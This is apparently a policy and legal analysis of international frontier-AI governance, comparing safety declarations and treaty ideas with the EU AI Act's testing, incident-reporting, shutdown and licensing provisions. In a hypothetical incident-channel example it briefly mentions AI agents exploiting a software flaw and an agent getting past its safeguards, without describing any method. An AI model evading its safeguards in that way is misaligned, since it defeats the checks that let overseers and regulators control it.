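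The G20's great advantage is that its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union, so Britain would not have to bring the two leading AI powers together. In Osaka in 2019, during Trump's first term, both joined the G20's other members in endorsing non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's work, including that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe.

Those principles were easy to accept because they required nothing specific. Any member can still block a stronger text, and Trump will be in office throughout Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 also has no permanent staff to check what happens after a summit. Britain's best chance may therefore be to extend what the United States and China have already accepted with each other. Other members could ask to receive incident warnings through a similar channel, and the two countries could share their testing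 practices with the rest. This would be a modest result for a year's work, but it would involve both governments that did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call.

### American pressure on EU rules

American officials have pressed the EU to soften its digital laws since early 2025, often during disputes over tariffs. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative's office threatened European service companies, including Mistral AI, with fees or restrictions.

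The Commission has answered that the EU makes its own laws and will enforce them. So far it has acted accordingly on frontier models, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, including to American companies, in August 2026. But requests are a mild form of enforcement, and a large fine on an American developer would test the Commission's resolve much better.

Most American complaints concern digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition. American officials had also raised AI rules at the same time as trade, but the joint statement on trade that the EU and the United States published on 21 August 2025 does not mention the AI Act or change any duty of frontier developers. It does commit both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

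Pressure from the US government may still have influenced the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules but not those on frontier models. American companies wanted the delay, but European companies and several EU governments did too, so it is hard to say how much the US government contributed.

Europe's dependence on American technology gives the United States other ways to apply pressure. In the 2025 statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow. The declaration covers chips, energy and infrastructure and contains no safety tests for models. Three of its first signatories,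 Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, so a country can support controls on frontier AI and still sign the supply chain declaration.

### What a large market can ask for

Critics can argue that an agreement without the United States and China would be empty because its members could not inspect the leading laboratories or stop a training run. Such an agreement could even do harm if governments treated it as a solution and stopped pressing for more.

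The opposite view relies on companies wanting to sell in the EU. The EU has about 450 million people, and the AI Act applies to any company that offers a frontier model to them. Testing is also hard to confine to one region, because the model a developer evaluates for the AI Office is the same one it sells in Texas or Brazil. Similarly, in 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers worldwide.

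Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta chose not to release new Llama models that could process images in the EU, citing the bloc's unpredictable regulation. A developer is more likely to do this if the conditions are expensive to meet or if Europe is a small part of its sales. Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea could make withdrawal much more costly by setting the same conditions as the EU, and Washington would find it harder to punish them all with tariffs.

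A dispute over aviation suggests how much such a coalition could achieve. From 2012 the EU required foreign airlines to pay for the carbon emissions of their flights to and from Europe, including emissions outside European airspace. The Court of Justice had found this lawful, but China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, and in 2016 the UN's aviation agency adopted a weaker global scheme.

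The United States and China objected mainly to paying for what their aircraft did outside Europe. A rule that models must pass independent tests before they are sold in Europe is easier to defend, because it applies to a product in the European market. Requiring European inspectors to be present during training in California would look much more like the airline charge, and the US government could forbid American developers to comply. A coalition with a large market can therefore realistically insist on evaluation, documentation and incident reports for the models it buys, but not on controlling how companies train them abroad.

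## How the proposals compare and where they meet EU law

Since 2023, governments and companies have signed several voluntary texts on frontier AI and one treaty, which is not yet in force. No signed text provides for government inspections inside laboratories. The last row of the table shows the AI Act for comparison, because it already binds developers and lets an outside authority check them.

| Text | Form | Members | Main duties | Verification | Status in early December 2026 |
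|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code (2023) | Voluntary code | G7 governments; 20 organisations reported in the first round | 11 actions, including testing and sharing information on incidents | Companies answer a public questionnaire | In use |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Company pledge | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risk stays intolerable | None beyond publication | 12 companies had published a policy by December 2025 |
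| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | Governments must have measures to assess and reduce AI's risks | Governments report to one another | Not in force |
| Finnish and Norwegian call (September 2026) | Declaration | 29 countries and the Commission's president | Asks for testing, outside evaluation and incident sharing; explore an institution | None so far | Experts are to study options |
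| US–China understandings (September 2026) | Political understanding | Two governments | Hold a dialogue; set up an incident channel | None | Unclear whether the channel works |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Company pledge, also signed by Trump | Six companies | Four layers of internal and external control | Outside auditors, without a common method | Signed |
| Hungary's paper (October 2026) | Non-paper | Hungary | Admit experts to laboratories; name national contact points | Experts could stop a model | No negotiating mandate |
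| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Declaration with company pledges | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups | Common evaluation framework, public repository, shutdown mechanisms | None | No draft framework yet |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Researchers' draft | None | Limits on training; large groups of chips in monitored facilities | Inspections, chip tracking, intelligence | No government has adopted it |
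| AI Act (2024) | EU regulation | 27 member states; every provider selling in the EU | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure models | The AI Office can demand information and access | Enforceable since August 2026 |

Most of these proposals include some mixture of testing, outside evaluation, incident sharing, published results, consultation at a capability threshold, and a duty to pause or stop. How EU law treats each duty often depends on whether the model is already on sale in the EU.

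### Testing and outside evaluators

Developers that sell a frontier model in the EU must already evaluate it, so a global duty to test before release would change little for them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art methods but sets no pass mark. The Code of Practice could include tests that governments had agreed on, or the Commission could ask Europe's standards bodies to turn them into a harmonised standard. But banning the sale of a model until it reaches a certain score would require amending the Act.

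EU law permits more outside evaluation than it requires. The AI Office can demand access to a model, and signatories of the Code should bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. A foreign safety institute has no right of its own to test models, but the AI Office could involve one today because it may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The Act sets conditions on these experts' expertise, objectivity and independence from AI companies, but not on their nationality. A tester from Britain's AI Security Institute could therefore examine a model for the AI Office, but would have to keep the results confidential, even from the institute.

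Hungary and Dario Amodei propose placing permanent evaluators in AI laboratories. Before a model goes on sale, evaluators could work there only if the company invited them, unless the Parliament and the Council narrowed the research exclusion in Article 2(8) of the AI Act.

### Incidents and published results

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It does not cover near misses, but legislators could include them by widening the definition of a serious incident in Article 3. In the meantime, companies can join a voluntary scheme such as Singapore's. The confidentiality rule in Article 78 is an obstacle to the AI Office sending reports abroad.

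Publishing safety test results is mostly voluntary. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but not the results of their safety tests. Signatories to the Code are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies are free to add more to the repository planned in Paris, but the AI Office could not deposit confidential results it had obtained under the Act. The next revision of the Code could include a common format for published results, while a general duty to publish would again require legislation.

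### Consulting other governments and stopping a model

The Finnish and Norwegian call describes an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. EU law permits the Commission to take part in such a meeting but doesn't require it to consult anyone outside the EU. Part of the process already exists, since developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. Other governments could learn from the list that a model is classed as having systemic risk, but not how well it did in a test on biological weapons.

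The Commission could also bring an international capability threshold into EU law quite quickly. Article 51 allows it to use a delegated act to add benchmarks to the criteria for systemic risk. Under Article 97, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. A meeting of states called at a few days' notice would be harder to fit into EU procedure. If the meeting could take decisions with legal effects, Article 218(9) TFEU would require the Council to adopt the EU's position first. With so little notice, the Council would need to have agreed on general instructions in advance.

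The Commission can already restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, but it has no clear power to stop a model's training. Companies can build the shutdown mechanisms they promised in Paris, but EU competition law is an obstacle to any agreement among them to delay their models. A pause imposed by law would avoid this problem, because the ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply where the law leaves companies no choice.

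An international body that could order a European developer to stop would also raise a constitutional question. The Court of Justice does not accept treaties that let an outside body give binding interpretations of EU law. In 2019 it approved the investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada (opinion 1/17), partly because the tribunal could interpret only the agreement. A frontier AI treaty would be legally safer if the international body reported dangerous models and the Commission decided whether EU law allowed it to order the developer to stop.

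### Example: an incident channel with a 72-hour deadline

Suppose that the signatories of the September call set up an international channel, and that developers must send it a first report within 72 hours of suspecting that their model caused serious harm. For signatories of the Code, the new deadline would be stricter in three of the four categories:

| What the model led to | Code: first report to the AI Office | Difference with a 72-hour rule |
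|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The Code stays stricter by 1 day |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 days earlier |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 7 days earlier |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 12 days earlier |

Companies in Europe already work to such a deadline under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. It requires operators of important services to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company can comply with both the Code and the channel by meeting whichever deadline comes first.

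A developer might report a cybersecurity breach to the channel two days before reporting it to the AI Office. The Code's drafters could prevent this by shortening its deadlines to match the channel's. Meta has not signed the Code, so to hold Meta to the same deadline, the Commission would have to argue that "without undue delay" in Article 55 now means 72 hours. That argument would get stronger as other developers met the deadline, but only an amendment to Article 55 would settle the question. If the EU had concluded a treaty containing the deadline, it would owe the other parties such an amendment.

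The AI Office might receive a report first and want to send it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Article 78 allows confidentiality arrangements with foreign "regulatory authorities", and on a literal reading the institute is not one, because it does not regulate companies. A lawyer could argue that a government body that helps to supervise AI is close enough to qualify. An international secretariat would have a weaker case, because it is not the authority of any country.

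What the AI Office can share therefore depends on the content. It could warn the institute that AI agents were exploiting a particular flaw in widely used software, as long as the warning revealed no confidential details. Sharing a summary without the company's name would be riskier, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could probably guess which one it was. The AI Office could share the full report, with logs and a description of how the agent got past its safeguards, only once it had an arrangement with a body that qualifies.

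A critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act fails to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Publishing information can help competitors copy a product, whereas a regulator can be required to keep it confidential. The criticism is slightly overstated, because Article 78 provides for some confidential exchanges. But it is fair with respect to safety institutes, which could protect confidential information as well as many regulators can.

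The easiest solution is for the developer to send the same report to the AI Office and the channel. Article 78 restricts only what authorities do with a company's secrets, so it does not stop the company from sharing them. This solution depends on the developer's cooperation, and it may not be enough where a report affects national security. Under Recital 167, authorities should also protect security interests and the integrity of classified information, and a company cannot waive those protections on a government's behalf.

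Amending Article 78 to cover safety institutes and international bodies would be a permanent solution. A treaty concluded by the EU could give the same permission, because it would rank above the Act. If the reports contained personal data, such as messages an agent had copied from a stranger's account, the treaty would also have to satisfy the Court's privacy requirements.

### Example: a licence before training

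A treaty could instead forbid anyone to start a training run above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, without a licence from their own authorities. Each party would license the runs on its own territory, and inspectors from an international body would check a sample of them.

**Competence.** The Commission would probably claim that only the EU could conclude this treaty, because the licence would cover the same kind of model as the AI Act, use the same measure and guard against the same risks. The Act also requires providers to address risks that come from a model's development. A member state could answer that the legislators deliberately left pre-market research out of the Act, and that exclusive competence extends only as far as the EU's common rules. Both arguments have merit, but the Commission's is stronger for models that a company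 intends to sell, and the member state's for models that will never leave a university or a ministry.

**Legal basis.** The Council must base its decision to conclude a treaty on an article that gives the EU power over the subject. The natural choice is Article 114 TFEU, on the internal market, which is also the main basis of the AI Act. But in 2000 the Court annulled an EU ban on nearly all tobacco advertising (C-376/98), because Article 114 is not a general power to regulate the market. A measure has to remove real obstacles to trade or competition, or prevent likely ones. Supporters of the treaty could argue that 27 different licensing systems would be such an obstacle, but this would be harder to argue for models that nobody plans to sell. Article 352 TFEU could serve instead, since it allows the EU to pursue its objectives where the founding treaties give it no specific power, but it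 requires every member state's government to agree.

The licence would apply before a model goes on the market, a stage that Article 2(8) excludes. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. If both exclusions stayed as they are, a developer could avoid needing a licence under EU law by calling its training run research, and the EU would be in breach of the treaty. Legislators would have to write an exception for large training runs into both provisions and justify it under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific freedom. A limit on a handful of very large runs would be easier to defend than MIRI's ban on whole lines of research.

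**National security.** The EU cannot promise that the French army, for example, will ask for a licence. If the treaty covered military training runs, member states would have to join it themselves, as parties to a mixed agreement. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusions mention systems and models, so lawyers could argue that the Act still applies to a general-purpose model built only for armies. That argument would probably fail, because the same paragraph protects the member states' powers in general terms.

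**Amending the Act.** The Commission can adjust the compute threshold for the Act's duties by delegated act, but it cannot use one to require developers to get a licence. The Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law or amend the Act, decide who grants licences and provide for appeals. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the Digital Omnibus on AI took about eight months. A licensing law would probably take longer than the Omnibus because it would be more controversial.

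Legislators could build on an approval procedure that already exists in EU law. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, companies need approval from a national authority to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, and the authority can carry out unannounced inspections. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test is approved by default, unless national law rules this out. That default is convenient for a company testing recruitment software, but in a licensing treaty for frontier models it would give developers a reason to apply when officials were too busy to read the application.

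### The signatures of September and November

If Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call on behalf of the EU, she needed the Council's approval first, even though the call has no legal force. The Court of Justice settled this in *Council v Commission* (2016), a case about Switzerland's payment to Croatia. Finland and Hungary supported the Council in that case.

The Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service later agreed on a procedure for such texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017). The institutions used a procedure of this kind for the New Delhi summit. Six days before the summit's closing declaration, the Council's secretariat sent national delegations the draft that the Commission was to endorse for the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).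 The practice extends beyond AI. The Council of the EU (2026) also put the signing of a non-binding critical minerals memorandum with the United States on the agenda of the member states' ambassadors, but then withdrew the item.

It is unclear whether the Council approved von der Leyen's signature of the September call in the same way. Lawyers could dispute whether it had to, since she may have signed only for the Commission. The call also differs substantially from the Swiss text, in which one side promised the other money. It consists mostly of requests to others, so the Commission could treat it much like a joint speech.

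The Commission's power to represent the EU abroad gives it some freedom. CEJE (2024), a centre for European legal studies in Geneva, describes the line between the Council's policy-making and the Commission's representation as blurry. It contrasts the Swiss judgment with another case, in which the Court held that the Commission alone should submit the EU's written observations to an international court. Before the Swiss judgment, Garcia Andrade (2016) observed that the Commission was signing more and more non-binding texts, relying on a broad reading of this power.

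The Council has the better argument, because the call favours exploring a new international institution, and whether the EU wants one is a policy choice. But a court is unlikely to decide the question. The normal time limit for challenging an EU decision is two months, plus ten days for distance. If that period began at the launch, it ended around 1 December.

Finland and the Netherlands both signed the September call and the Paris Declaration. Neither text is legally binding, so signing created no obligation that could conflict with the AI Act, and the ban on member states making their own treaties in this field does not apply. Member states have signed alongside EU institutions before. The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* of February 2025 lists the Netherlands and, separately, "European Commission (and the 27 member states)" as signatories.

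The Dutch government cannot write its own safety rules for frontier models, because the AI Act generally harmonises fully and only the Commission enforces its rules on these models. In Paris, the Netherlands promised to help ensure compliance with the safety standards of "competent national authorities". For frontier models sold in the EU, it can keep this promise only by supporting the AI Office. The promise to protect whistleblowers is easier to keep, because EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act and lets governments offer them more protection.

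Lawyers could dispute how far Finland and the Netherlands may go in writing the common evaluation framework with Canada and Norway. The duty of sincere cooperation applies even where a text is not binding. If the framework stays a collection of methods, the legal risk is small. If the two governments formally submitted it to a UN body as the basis for international rules, the Commission could compare this to Greece's proposal to the shipping agency, which broke EU law. It would be awkward for the Commission to object to Finland's role in the September call, however, because the Commission's own president signed it too.

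Hungary may circulate a paper within the EU and press the Council to act. According to Bede, Zoltán Tanács asked for this when he said the EU should take the initiative together. The legal risk begins if Hungary opens talks with other countries by itself, because it would need the EU's authorisation for duties that the AI Act already covers.

Of the paper's proposals, national contact points are the one Hungary could most plausibly pursue with non-EU governments, since they would exchange warnings and leave developers' duties unchanged. It is disputed whether Hungary could do the same with evaluators in laboratories, because they would work before a model goes on the market. The Council could not remove this uncertainty simply by having the EU and its member states negotiate together. In *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), on broadcasters' rights, the CJEU annulled a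 decision that provided for such joint participation in talks on a matter that belonged to the EU alone.

### Ways to fit a treaty to EU law

A minimum-standard clause allows each party to keep or adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires. It is the easiest way to protect the AI Act, and the Council of Europe's convention already contains one. But developers would still have to follow different rules in different places, which is one of the problems they hope a treaty would end. Trading partners may also suspect the EU of using stricter rules to keep out their products.

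Disconnection clauses let EU members apply EU law among themselves instead of a treaty's rules. They make sense when EU law is stricter than the treaty. A treaty that required a licence for training would be stricter than the present AI Act, so a broad clause could remove the treaty's main duty inside the EU. Other governments would have good reason to refuse such a clause. It would also be of little use for data centre inspections, which check obligations owed to every party. Negotiators could limit the clause to subjects where EU law gives at least as much protection as the treaty.

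Mutual recognition would spare companies from having the same model tested repeatedly. The AI Office would accept evaluations by institutes such as the Japanese or British one, and those institutes would accept the AI Office's. The Act already allows testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to certify some high-risk systems, but it has no similar rule for frontier models.

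Experience with medicines suggests that this would take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but American regulators did not accept every member state's inspectors until 2019. Each authority would also depend on the others' competence, and developers would prefer the most lenient one. The AI Office could reduce these risks by accepting foreign results as evidence while keeping its right to retest models.

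European governments may have another reason to accept some foreign evaluations. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which independent experts wrote between May and September 2026, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It concentrates on access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Europe could offer to recognize American tests in exchange for such access. But it might also concede that recognition because it has no alternative supplier, in which case the tests would protect nobody.

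Shared technical standards require less trust, since each authority can run the same test itself. The international network of safety institutes could develop the methods, and European standards bodies could adopt them. Setting standards is also slow. The Commission asked for the first standards under the AI Act in May 2023 and did not publish the reference to one until 2026. Specialists from large companies tend to fill the standards committees, because few universities or campaign groups can afford to send someone to meetings for years.

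The EU can join a treaty or institution as a member only if the founding text admits regional organisations. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stubb's preferred model, admits only states. If a frontier AI body copied that rule, the 27 member governments would have to defend the EU's interests there, even though the Commission supervises frontier AI in the EU.

EU membership would complicate voting in an international AI body. In the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which the EU joined in 1991, the EU has to tell the other members before each meeting whether it or its member states will vote on each item. An argument over who holds the European vote would be a serious weakness in a body that had to decide within days whether an AI model was too dangerous. A single declaration of how powers are divided between the EU and its member states, made when the EU joins,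 would help, though it would need updating whenever the AI Act changed.

### Would a weak global text dilute the AI Act?

However weak a declaration is, it cannot change the AI Act. For example, the New Delhi declaration's passage on secure AI praises "industry-led voluntary measures" and mentions no binding duty for developers. The EU endorsed the declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The Commission still gained its enforcement powers on schedule six months later.

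A treaty would be riskier because it could prevail over the Act, but a minimum-standard clause would remove most of that risk. The Parliament could also refuse its consent to a treaty that lacked such a clause.

The Act's own flexible wording is the more likely route to dilution. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art". If most governments endorsed an undemanding set of tests, developers could argue that those tests were now the state of the art and that the AI Office had no grounds to require more. The best protection is for the AI Office's own testers to help write the international methods, which is a reason for the Commission to join the Paris framework instead of leaving it to three member states.

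Politics matters more than legal wording. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 by ordinary legislation, without any treaty. Opponents of the AI Act could cite a weak global agreement as proof that Europe was out of step. The Parliament and the Council could then loosen the rules on frontier models too, and no treaty clause can prevent them from doing so.

### Is the EU an inflexible negotiator?

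The opposite worry, that the Commission cannot bargain because the AI Act has already fixed its position, is partly justified. Its negotiators cannot trade away a duty in Article 55 and expect the Parliament to agree. They also cannot negotiate on behalf of national armies, and 27 governments will examine every draft.

The Commission has more room to negotiate than this suggests. In a 2015 case about linking the EU's carbon market to Australia's, the Court held that the Council may give the Commission directives and make it consult a committee, but may not dictate its detailed negotiating positions. Delgado (2015) explains that the Court based this on the separate role Article 218 gives each institution. The Commission can also offer changes to the Code, new benchmarks or a different compute threshold without a new law, although the Parliament and the Council could veto the benchmarks and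 the threshold.

Other governments face similar limits. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty, and the next president can withdraw from a political understanding made without it. The EU takes longer to make commitments, but once it has concluded a treaty, the Commission can take a member state to court for breaking it. The EU already has a law and a supervisor, which is an advantage for a partner that wants evaluation and incident reports. Talks with the EU on a training licence would be much harder, because its negotiators would be promising a law that the Parliament and the Council had not yet passed.
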